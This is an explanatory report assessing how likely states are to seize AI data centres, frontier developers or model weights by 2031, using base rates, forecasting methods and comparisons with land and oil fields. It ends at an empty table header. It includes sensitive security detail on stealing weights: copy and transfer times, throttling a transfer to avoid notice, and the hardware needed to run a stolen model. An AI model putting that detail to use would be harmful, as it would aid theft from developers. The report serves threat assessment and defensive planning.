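# How likely are states to seize AI compute or model weights? Threat assessment and base rates

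## What a state could seize, and why it might want to

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on machines that companies own and that sit within some government's jurisdiction. A state that wanted control of such a system could seize the machines, copy the trained model, or take over the company that built it. Governments have taken control of oil fields, railways and factories by decree, by pressuring the owners and by military force.

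### Chips, buildings, weights and people

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train one on large amounts of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well. The final numbers, stored in a file, are the model weights. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a thief can copy the file without removing the original.

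In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips and the data centres that house them. Meta, Microsoft and xAI rely mainly on Nvidia's graphics processors, while Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Because the chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them all into "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

An AI data centre is a building, or a cluster of buildings usually less than 10 km apart, with one hardware owner or operator. Epoch AI follows 99 of them through satellite images and permits. Their computing equipment has a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW), or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads, against a peak demand of 11 GW for the whole of New York City. In autumn 2026 the five largest were all in the United States:

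| Site | Owner of the hardware | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

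These are outsiders' estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of such power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The sites are also still growing. The same ranking projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028, nearly three times San Diego's average electricity draw.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimates that New Carlisle had cost about $39.3 billion by October 2026 and Abilene $31.2 billion by November. Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August, when it was a quarter smaller than the table shows. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical 1 GW site costs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, and they age quickly. Epoch AI's model spreads the purchase price over the equipment's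 working life, which puts the yearly cost of the site at about $7 billion if the equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. A seized site would lose much of its value within a few years unless the state could keep getting new chips.

A government could also control a data center through its electricity supply. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, xAI (now part of SpaceXAI) put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to power Colossus 2 quickly. Anyone with authority over those turbines could stop much of the computing at the Tennessee site without seizing the chips.

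The firms that make the best-known models mostly rent their computing hardware. OpenAI rents the great bulk of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to use the whole capacity of Colossus 1, an older Memphis site whose chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page, belong to SpaceXAI, a competing developer of frontier models. A government that took over Anthropic would therefore get the weights, the staff and a set of rental contracts, but it would also need the chips to run a working AI programme. If it seized only Colossus 1, it would get the chips and a dispute with two companies, but would still need the weights and staff.

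A state would also need the people who train the models. Seized weights would give it only one model, and rivals overtake a model within months. A fairly small number of researchers and engineers know how to train the next one, and only part of that knowledge is written down in code and documents.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The US government therefore has legal authority over most of the world's AI compute, and would have to deal with only a handful of firms to seize it. A US takeover could involve far more chips than a seizure by any other country that hosts American data centres.

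### Home, host and rival states

The home state is the government of the developer's country, which for most leading developers means the United States or China. It has the most motives to seize compute or weights and the least need to use force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest statement of the American motives in 2024, in the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*. The first is military. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and he thinks no government would leave such a weapon under a chief executive's command. The second is to keep the weights from Chinese intelligence, which he doubts any private company could do without the state's help. The third is safety. He argues that firms racing one another will cut corners, while a single national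 project could use part of its lead to make sure the system is under control.

All of this assumes that superintelligence is close. If AI is only a very useful product, the military and safety motives weaken, but ordinary ones such as money remain. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), President Trump showed interest in June 2026 in public equity stakes in the leading AI developers, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. The essay lists four developments that could push Washington towards tighter control: a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger, for instance in hacking or biology; a major training run that officials learn of too late; armed forces that come to depend on a supplier's models; and a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. A state that depends on a supplier has reason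 to fear the supplier's veto, and the Pentagon's 2026 threat against Anthropic grew out of that kind of dispute.

The host state is the government of the country where a foreign-owned data centre stands. Most such sites are much smaller than the American ones, but some large ones are planned. Epoch AI's data set includes a 5 GW campus in the United Arab Emirates, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and operate with several American firms. The host's obvious motives are revenue and bargaining leverage. Before construction, the investor can go elsewhere, so the host has to offer attractive terms. Afterwards, the owner has tens of billions of dollars invested in a site that depends on the host's grid, and will put up with a lot before leaving. The host could ask for higher taxes, a share of the ownership, or computing time for its own ministries. A host at war, or under pressure from a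 powerful neighbour, might also want to keep the site from someone else. Outright seizure is less attractive because the servers have a short life and the owner may be able to disable them remotely. A host that took the site would probably get only one generation of chips.

A rival state is one that competes with either of the others. Its two main motives conflict. One is to catch up, and China has reason to want other people's compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. So far, though, Chinese buyers have been able to narrow the gap less conspicuously, through smuggling. Smugglers had brought an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of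 the country's total. A state that can get chips through middlemen, or copy weights over a network, has less reason to send soldiers to take them.

The rival's other motive is denial. If it believes that an enemy's AI project will soon upset the military balance, it gains by stopping the project even if it gets nothing for itself. It may also fear that the enemy will lose control of what it builds. The ability to damage the project is also useful in a negotiation, even if the rival never does so.

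A single government can have more than one of these roles. The United States is Anthropic's home state, would host any Chinese-owned site on its territory, and is China's rival. The roles matter for a forecast because each comes with different tools and a different history, so a base rate from one is a poor guide to another.

### Reference classes and base rates

Land clearing for the Colossus 2 data centre began in February 2025. Data centres of this size are too new to have a useful record of seizures, so forecasters have to take their numbers from older cases.

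Suppose a woman wants to estimate how likely it is that someone will steal her bicycle this year. She knows nothing about local thieves' plans, but she learns that thieves stole 300 of the 10,000 bicycles kept on the street in her city last year. Those 10,000 bicycles are her reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to her own to be useful for the estimate. The base rate is how often the event happened in that class, here 3% a year. She starts from that figure, then raises it because her bicycle is new and expensive and lowers it because she uses two locks.

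Most of the difficulty is in choosing the class. Counting every bicycle in the country, including those in locked garages, would have given her a lower rate. Counting only expensive bicycles outside railway stations would have given her a higher but less certain rate, because there would have been fewer cases. The unit matters too. Someone who parks at the station ten times a year needs the theft rate per visit, while someone who leaves a bicycle there all year needs the rate per year.

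The same choices arise with states. We could ask how often governments nationalise a large company, which gives a rate per year. Or we could ask how often an army that reaches a valuable plant takes it over and keeps it running. That gives a rate per opportunity, which has to be multiplied by the chance that an army reaches the plant at all. The adjustments then depend on how far a data centre resembles an oil field, and people who write about AI hold quite different views on that.

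### Four expectations

Aschenbrenner made the boldest forecast, writing that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In his rough scenario, startling gains in 2025 and 2026 persuade scientists and officials that AGI is near. A frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside an American laboratory, then alarms them. The US government considers whether it needs a Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He expected the government to respond late and clumsily, then act all at once, as it did with Covid in March 2020.

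Aschenbrenner did not insist on formal nationalisation. He wrote that the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture that the laboratories join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). This makes the prediction much broader, since a joint venture that the owners freely accepted would not be a seizure. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, found that as of 21 May 2026 his technical predictions had mostly held up and his political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not used its emergency production powers for such a project. His forecast period runs until the end of 2028.

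The Cairo Review essay predicts that governments will get what they want through measures short of a takeover. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that would take a long time to settle. Reporting rules, security clearances, defence contracts and a priority claim on computing power would give the state most of the same control while leaving the firms in private hands. The essay argues that China has even less need for a takeover because it can already steer its companies through party channels, security reviews and chip allocation.

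Another argument against seizure, made in the same essay, is that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers, slow down and fall behind, even with privileged access to the state's computers. One well-known episode supports this. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and the board took him back within five days. But those employees had an offer of work from Microsoft. If a government took over every leading laboratory at once, researchers would have fewer places to go. A government that wanted only to deny a model to an enemy might not mind losing the researchers.

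The last expectation is that rival states would sooner attack a data centre than try to hold it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which states slow one another's AI projects by sabotage or the threat of it. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes a project hard to hide and easy to damage, though they caution that this could change. To use a captured site, an invader would also need its power supply, its technicians and a flow of spare parts during a war. Damaging a site takes much less, and attackers have already struck data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

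## Stating the question so that cases can be counted

Some of the disagreement among those forecasters is about words. The Cairo Review essay warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains. Aschenbrenner would have counted a joint venture that the laboratories joined willingly as a government AI project, while the essay treats similar arrangements as alternatives to a takeover.

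Gamblers ran into the same problem in January 2026, when US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in a raid that killed 75 people. The prediction market Polymarket had been taking bets on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, and it ruled that the raid was not an invasion. According to Quartz, the contract required "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The ruling drew criticism and left millions of dollars in bets unresolved.

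Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and answer it with a definite yes or no. "Will a state seize AI?" fails because she would need to know which state, whether it must take the chips, the weights or the company, whether a court order counts as well as military force, how much control is enough, and by what date. Until a forecaster fixes these details, nobody can say which past cases to count.

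The wording of the question can change the answer a lot. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a question on a play-money prediction market, separates "hard" from "soft" nationalisation. Hard nationalisation requires the US government to gain majority ownership or comprehensive control of a company. Soft nationalisation requires only that it adopt measures from two of three groups, covering management, operations and finance. Permanent government liaisons inside the company and a federal licence for large training runs would be enough, even if the shareholders kept every share. In September 2025, traders put the chance that at least one frontier company would be nationalised by January 2030 at 78% for soft nationalisation and 47% for hard. For OpenAI alone, the figures were 49% and 21%.

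Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* seems easier to satisfy than hard nationalisation, since it requires only that the government assume "ownership or control" of a major laboratory. Yet traders gave it a lower probability, 23%. Its earlier deadline explains part of the gap. The first question also covers many more companies, since a developer can qualify with little more than $10 million of computing. These prices are weak evidence about the real probability because small play-money markets are noisy.

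### Six events

The table below defines six events that together cover the main ways a state could take AI compute or weights, or destroy a data centre. All six have the same deadline, 31 December 2031, a little over five years away.

| Event | What happens | Threshold | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home takeover | A home state takes ownership or operating control of a frontier developer without its free consent | For 90 days the state has at least half the voting shares, or the power to choose the chief executive or to decide what the firm trains and releases | A stake or contract that the owners were free to refuse; rules for the whole industry |
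| Compelled access | A legally binding order makes a developer hand over weights, compute or use of a model, while its owners keep the firm | The developer complies at least in part | A threat without an order; an order to withhold a model from customers |
| Host-state taking | A host state takes a foreign-owned AI data centre, or forces its sale or transfer | The owner loses majority ownership or control of operations for 90 days | Higher taxes or electricity prices; a sale that the owner wanted |
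| Armed capture | Foreign forces occupy and hold an AI data centre or a plant that makes AI chips | They hold it for 30 days, whether or not it still works | A raid; a blockade |
| Armed strike | A state deliberately damages a data centre by physical force without holding it | The damage stops some of the site's computing for 24 hours | Hacking; a missile aimed at something else |
| Weight theft | A state's agents copy the weights of a frontier model without permission | They get a complete copy while the model is still at the frontier | Downloading weights that the developer has published; imitating a model from its answers |

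The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. A cutoff of 60 days would work as well as 90, provided the forecaster chooses it before looking at the cases. Otherwise, the forecaster may be tempted to adjust it so that a favourite example counts the way they want.

"Frontier developer" also needs a definition that will not go out of date. Manifold's question uses fixed amounts of money and computation, so more firms qualify each year as training runs grow. *Long list of AI questions* uses a moving threshold, defining a leading laboratory as one that, within the last two years, has carried out a training run at least a hundredth as large as the largest run up to that time. A hundredth would still include many minor firms, so the table uses a tenth. An AI data centre here means a site with at least 10 MW of computing equipment used mainly for AI, or about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's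 ratio of chips to power. But the count of armed strikes covers data centres of every kind, because a count limited to large AI sites would include almost no cases.

The events can overlap. An invading army might hold a data centre for two months and then blow it up as it withdrew, which would count as both a capture and a strike. Adding the six probabilities would therefore overstate the chance that at least one of the events happens.

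### Stakes, threats and late discoveries

Some cases are close to the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing whether to give the US government 5% of its shares, worth nearly $43 billion, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. That stake is too small for a home takeover, but the size of a stake is a poor guide to control. The government owns nearly 10% of Intel but has no board seat. In U.S. Steel it has only a golden share, which carries no ordinary equity but lets it veto plant closures. A golden share in an AI developer would meet the threshold if it let officials decide which models the firm trained and released.

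Consent is harder to judge. OpenAI made the offer itself, but a firm might volunteer a small stake to avoid losing a larger one. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public share with board positions. The best evidence would be how the government treats a firm that stays out. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI*, reported that Anthropic was not part of the talks about equity. OpenAI's consent would look free if the government left Anthropic alone, but much less free if Anthropic then lost licences or contracts for staying out.

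A rescue raises the same difficulty. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the government turn the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. Taking over a bankrupt developer counts as a seizure if Congress does it by law, but not if the owners could have sold to someone else and chose the government. The same rule applies to the large stakes the US government took in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG during the financial crisis of the late 2000s, then sold once the companies had recovered. Counting all three as seizures would raise the base rate, but much of that rate would reflect how often large companies fail.

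A threat that a government never carries out does not count as any of the six events, even if it works. If a ministry threatens to commandeer a model and the developer then drops its objections, the ministry gets what it wanted without issuing an order. A rate of compelled access will therefore understate the state's influence. Including threats in the count would not help much, because officials make many of them in private. A better approach is to keep a separate list of known threats, such as the Pentagon's against Anthropic in 2026, and record how often firms gave way.

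A theft may come to light years after it happens. Suppose spies copy a frontier model in 2029 and a defector reveals it in 2034. Tetlock's clairvoyant would answer yes to a question about theft by the end of 2031. A prediction market would have resolved to no under a rule like Manifold's, which applies when the facts are still unclear 30 days after the deadline. The table uses the date of the copying because the harm comes from the theft, not its disclosure. Scoring forecasts in 2032 requires a second question about whether a developer or government has confirmed a theft by then, and its probability will be lower.

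### From counts to probabilities

With the events defined, a forecaster can divide the number of qualifying cases by the number of chances for one to happen. For home takeovers, we could count chances by country and year, or by firm and year. For armed capture, counting by crisis or invasion is more useful.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared the number of times states used force with the number of pairs of countries in a position to fight each other. In an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he explained that counting every pair would make states look more peaceful than they are. There are more countries than there used to be, and so more pairs, but some of those pairs have little reason to fight. What happens in Bolivia, for example, matters little to Botswana.

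A rate can also be sound but measure something else. *Will the US government control the first AGI?* finds that the US government controlled the development of 7.7 of 27.5 important technologies invented since 1880, or 28%, where control means the ability to make at least half the important decisions. (The fractions arise because several parties shared some inventions.) This 28% is not the chance of a home takeover, because the denominator is inventions, not firms or years, and the numerator includes projects that the government set up itself rather than seized, such as the Manhattan Project.

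We need to convert a yearly rate into a probability over several years. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) uses a list of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, on average 1.91 years apart, or about 0.52 wars a year. Multiplying by five gives 2.6, which is the expected number of new wars in five years but can't be a probability.

To get the probability, divide the period of t years into n short slices. If the yearly rate is r, the chance of an event in each slice is about rt/n, so the chance of getting through all n slices without one is (1 − rt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rt. The chance of at least one event is therefore

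P = 1 − exp(−rt).

With the war rate, this gives a probability of 41% over one year and 93% over five. The conversion makes little difference for rare events, since a rate of 1% a year becomes 4.9% over five years instead of 5%.

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that one event does not make another more or less likely. Statisticians call a process that meets these conditions a Poisson process. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the 1940s that outbreaks of war fitted it well, and van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, reached a similar result with 570 wars, including civil wars, from 1816 to 2007.

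### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose a forecaster has watched frontier developers for five years and seen no takeover by a home state. The observed rate is zero per year, but that doesn't show that a takeover is impossible.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this in the eighteenth century. Before looking at the record, he treated every value of the yearly chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without. After s events in n years, the chance of an event next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events in five years, that is 1/7, or 14%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, adds half an event and half a quiet year, which gives 0.5/6, or 8%.

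The exponential formula treats the rate as known, so neither figure should be put straight into it. At 1/7 a year, it gives a 51% chance of a takeover over the next five years. Under Laplace's rule, the estimate falls after each further year without a takeover, so the chance of five such years in a row is 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11, or 6/11, and the chance of at least one takeover is 45%. The same calculation with the Jeffreys prior gives 28%.

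These numbers are high for a record with no takeovers, mostly because of the prior, which is what a forecaster believes before seeing the data. Laplace's prior gives a 50% chance of a takeover in the first year, which hardly anyone would have accepted. Tom Davidson made this objection to using the rule to forecast AGI in a 2021 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years, and Laplace's rule still gave a 20% chance that they would succeed by 2036. When Davidson started from a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the answer fell to 4%.

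Five years of data have even less effect. The table keeps Laplace's single imaginary event but spreads it over more imaginary years.

| Imaginary record before the data | Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 2 years (Laplace) | 50% | 14% |
| 1 event in 10 years | 10% | 6.7% |
| 1 event in 100 years | 1% | 0.95% |

Someone who started with an estimate of 1% a year would still be at about 1% after five years without a seizure. Five such years are weak evidence for deciding whether the true annual chance is 1% or 10%. They would happen 95% of the time if it were 1% and 59% of the time if it were 10%, so they are only 1.6 times as likely at the lower rate.

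Splitting the same years into firm-years doesn't give us more evidence either. Five firms watched for five years with none taken make 25 firm-years, and Laplace's rule then gives each firm a 1/27 chance of being taken next year. But the chance that the government takes at least one of the five is 16%, about the same as the estimate from counting years alone. The firm-years may contain even less information than this calculation assumes, because one change of policy in Washington could affect all five firms at once.

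The only remedy is to find more cases. Political scientists have catalogued many expropriations of foreign investors by governments and many conquests of territory by armies. A forecaster can take a starting rate from either class of event and adjust it slightly using the short AI record. But oil fields and provinces differ from data centres, so the rate needs a further correction that is partly guesswork.

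### How counts go wrong

A larger class helps only if the cases are representative. *Is War Declining?* (Mogensen 2021), a set of notes on the statistics of war, describes how the economist Samuel Bowles estimated that warfare caused about 14% of deaths among hunter-gatherers. Bowles had searched for sources that reported data on violence between groups, so peaceful peoples were less likely to be included. When two anthropologists drew a random sample of nomadic foragers, about half of the societies had no killings by more than one attacker. Bowles replied that states had by then been suppressing violence in those societies, which would bias the random sample the other way. A list of famous nationalisations, such as that of the Suez Canal, has the same fault as Bowles's original sources because it omits the canals, mines and railways that governments left alone.

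Events also come in clusters. Mogensen cites a count by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset of "large" wars, the deadliest quarter of wars between states. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but ten of them came between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years. An average rate will be too low for a period like that and too high for a calm one, so it may help to calculate separate rates. The US government controlled 35% of the important technologies invented during the world wars and the Cold War, but 19% of those from other years. Both figures come from small samples, and the choice between them depends on whether today's rivalry with China resembles the Cold War. If a government takes five firms by one decree, counting five independent cases would make the rate look far more certain than it is, because all five takeovers came from a single decision.

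Secret cases make a count too low. If only a quarter of thefts come to light, two known thefts in ten years imply about eight real ones. But nobody knows the fraction, and estimating it from known thefts is circular. Delays in discovery make the problem worse, because the count for the most recent years will always be too low.

### Has war declined?

The hardest error to detect is relying on a rate that has changed. The nineteenth-century English historian Henry Thomas Buckle concluded from nearly forty years of peace that wars were clearly becoming rarer. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, points out that the following century was the most murderous in history.

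The argument resumed over the period since 1945, when great powers have rarely fought one another. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2011 that the rate of such wars had really fallen. He calculated that if they had continued at their 1495–1945 rate, the chance of only one (Korea) in 65 years would have been about one in a thousand.

Braumoeller disagreed. He put the historical chance of a great-power war at 2% a year, so the chance of 70 years in a row without one is 0.98^70, or 24%. A peace that long would happen by luck about a quarter of the time, so it doesn't prove that anything has changed. Statisticians usually ask for a probability below 5%, which would take nearly 150 years of peace. On Braumoeller's estimate, the peace would therefore have to last until almost the end of this century to show that the rate of very large wars had fallen.

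Mogensen was puzzled that Pinker and Braumoeller got such different odds when both relied mainly on the list of wars Levy published in 1983. Pinker's figure implies a rate of about one war every seven years, compared with one every fifty for Braumoeller. They were probably counting different things. Pinker refers to "wars between great powers", whereas Braumoeller writes of "systemic war" and told Popular Science that there had been one or two "big wars" per century. Their dispute about the course of history may therefore be partly about how big a war must be to count.

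Other researchers have disagreed in similar ways. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, found no evidence that the likelihood of a large war had changed in 200 years. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he said it would take another 100 to 140 years of peace to show a difference. But his list includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, used a list without that rule, which has 252 wars instead of 95. Many of the extra wars are from the nineteenth century. They found that conventional war had probably declined since 1950. Van Weezel's own study found a likely decline when it divided deaths by world population, but no convincing decline when it used raw death counts.

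Braumoeller's 150 years is how long it would take to prove that the rate had changed, and failing to prove a change does not show that the rate stayed the same. Mogensen quotes an example from an earlier paper by Spagat and van Weezel, in which a coin lands heads 50% of the time for 500 flips and then 30% of the time for the next 65. A test of all 565 flips would probably miss the change, even though it matters a lot to anyone betting on the next flip.

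A forecaster who has to give a number before it's clear which rate applies can calculate the chance under each rate and weight the results. At the pace of 1823 to 1939, the chance of a new large war within five years is 55%. From 1940 to 2003 there was one every 12.8 years on average, and at that pace the chance is 32%. A forecaster who gives the two rates equal weight would estimate 44%, and should report the range as well.

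## How compute and model weights differ from territory

Base rates for seizures of land, oil fields and factories are a good guide to seizures of data centres and model weights only if the gains and obstacles are similar. The table compares these five kinds of asset on eight properties that affect what a state would get by seizing them.

| | Land | Oil field | Factory | AI data centre | Model weights |
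|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a seizer copy it? | No | No | Only by building another | Only by building another, with scarce chips | Yes, in minutes or days |
| Can a seizer move it? | No | Only the oil | The machines, over months | The servers, over weeks or months | Yes, by network or on a disk |
| Can a seizer hide it? | No | No | Sometimes | Hardly, because of its size and power use | Yes |
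| Can the owner destroy it? | Hardly | The wells, but not the oil underground | Yes | Yes | Its own copies, but not a stolen one |
| Can the owner disable it from afar? | No | Rarely | Rarely | In part | Only if the seizer still needs the owner's key or servers |
| Can it run without its staff? | Yes, with other farmers | Yes, with other engineers | For a while | For a while | Yes, but improving it is hard |
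| What must a seizer keep supplying? | Seed and labour | Parts and equipment | Materials and parts | Electricity, cooling, parts and new chips | Chips and electricity to run it |
| How fast does it lose value? | Hardly at all | Over decades | Over years or decades | Over three to seven years | Within months |

### Copying, moving and hiding

Unlike territory, model weights can be stolen by copying, which leaves the developer with a working original. The developer may therefore not notice the theft and has nothing to win back by force. Several states could also hold the same model at once, which is impossible with a province.

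Model weights can be copied quickly. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) takes up 2.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could transfer that much data in 28 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or in about 47 hours at 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary home connection. Storing each parameter in 1 byte would halve both times, with some loss of quality.

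These times hold only if nobody interrupts the transfer. A thief who kept to 1 megabit a second to avoid attention would need 194 days, and by then the developer would probably have released a better model. This is why some security plans limit how fast data can leave a building.

Servers are harder to move than files but easier to move than an oil field. An occupier could load them onto lorries, as invaders have done with factory machinery, but would then need somewhere to run them. The newest equipment draws so much power and gives off so much heat that older data centres may need major upgrades before they can house it, according to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a qualitative model of how countries compete over AI.

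A home state can leave the servers where they are and give another company the right to use them over the network. A government could reassign existing computing capacity within weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory.

A large data centre is almost impossible to hide, but a stolen model can run on much less hardware. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 27 of them could hold the 2.1-terabyte file, and a few more would provide working memory. Four or five ordinary AI servers would be enough to run one copy for a small group of users. Serving millions of people or training a successor would take a large data centre.

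### What an owner can do about a loss

Owners have often destroyed assets they could not defend. Burning oil wells or smashing machines hurts the owner as well as the invader, so owners tend to wait until the last moment, when it may be too late. A developer can delete the weights at a threatened site and lose almost nothing, because it can keep another copy elsewhere.

*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) repeats an account of Iraqi forces ransacking the computers in Kuwait City in August 1990 and finding that the cash in the bank accounts had already been transferred abroad electronically. A developer could also send model weights abroad, but unlike a bank transfer, this leaves the original behind, so the developer would also have to delete every local copy before the soldiers arrived.

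The main measures, and their state at the end of 2026, are as follows.

| Measure | Effect on a seizer | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the weights | The file is useless without the key | Available |
| Deletion | The seizer gets the hardware without the model | Available, but needs warning or a working connection |
| Ending software support and repairs | The site becomes gradually less reliable | Available |
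| Location checks on chips | The maker or a regulator learns where the chips are | Available as optional software; Nvidia plans to require it of some customers |
| Chips that need a licence to start | The chips stop working without the owner's or regulator's approval | A proposal in the US Congress |
| A hidden kill switch | The maker can turn the chips off at will | Chinese regulators allege that Nvidia can do this, and Nvidia denies it |

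Only someone with the key can read encrypted model weights, so a soldier who took the disks out of a server would get nothing useful if the key was in another country. The weights are more exposed while the model is running, because the chip normally has to work on unencrypted numbers. Some recent Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data during processing, but an attacker with the chip in a laboratory has time to look for a way around it.

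How much encryption helps depends on who does the seizing. An invading army may be unable to reach whoever holds the key, but the developer's own government can send that person a court order.

Ending support takes effect slowly because software already on the machines keeps running. A state that seized them would notice mainly as parts failed and newer programs stopped working.

### Location checks and kill switches

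Most foreign AI data centres depend on American chips, so it matters whether the maker could turn them off after a seizure. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 and claimed, citing unnamed American AI experts, that the company had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, and that such features would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia had Chinese sales to protect, so its denial doesn't settle the matter. But the accusation is also weak evidence, and a forecaster should not assume that anyone can turn off a captured Nvidia chip.

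The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes optional software that uses the chips' confidential-computing features, rather than GPS, to show which country the chips are in. In systems of this kind, a computer at a known location can send a chip a message and time the reply, which only that chip could have produced. Signals travel about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must have come from less than 1,000 km away. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy.

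*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared several ways of locating chips. It judged messages of this kind the most practical method, with physical inspections to follow up anything suspicious. It expected the messages to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warned that the method's serious shortcomings had received too little attention.

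At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* put the tool's coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is a small share of the chips in use, since Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalty for non-compliance.

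The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by requiring a way to locate advanced chips, through inspections, sworn statements or electronic signals. The American chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reported that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, but that package still had to pass.

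The act would not let anyone disable a chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to check it before going online. He told Reuters in 2025 that he would propose rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

Location checks would do little against an open seizure. If a host government takes a data centre, the owner already knows where it is, and the new operator can cut the network cable. But a chip that had to renew a licence every month would eventually stop working if the cable were cut. Such licences would make seizure by a host state and armed capture much less attractive. They would also let Washington threaten any foreign data centre that used American chips, which would give other governments a reason to buy chips elsewhere.

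### How fast a captured data centre loses value

Suppose a state captures a 1 GW site whose servers are a year old. The Epoch AI cost estimates in the first section allow for equipment lifetimes of three to seven years. If the servers lose value in equal yearly steps, this is how much of their original value the captor would have:

| Time since capture | Three-year lifetime | Seven-year lifetime |
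|---|---|---|
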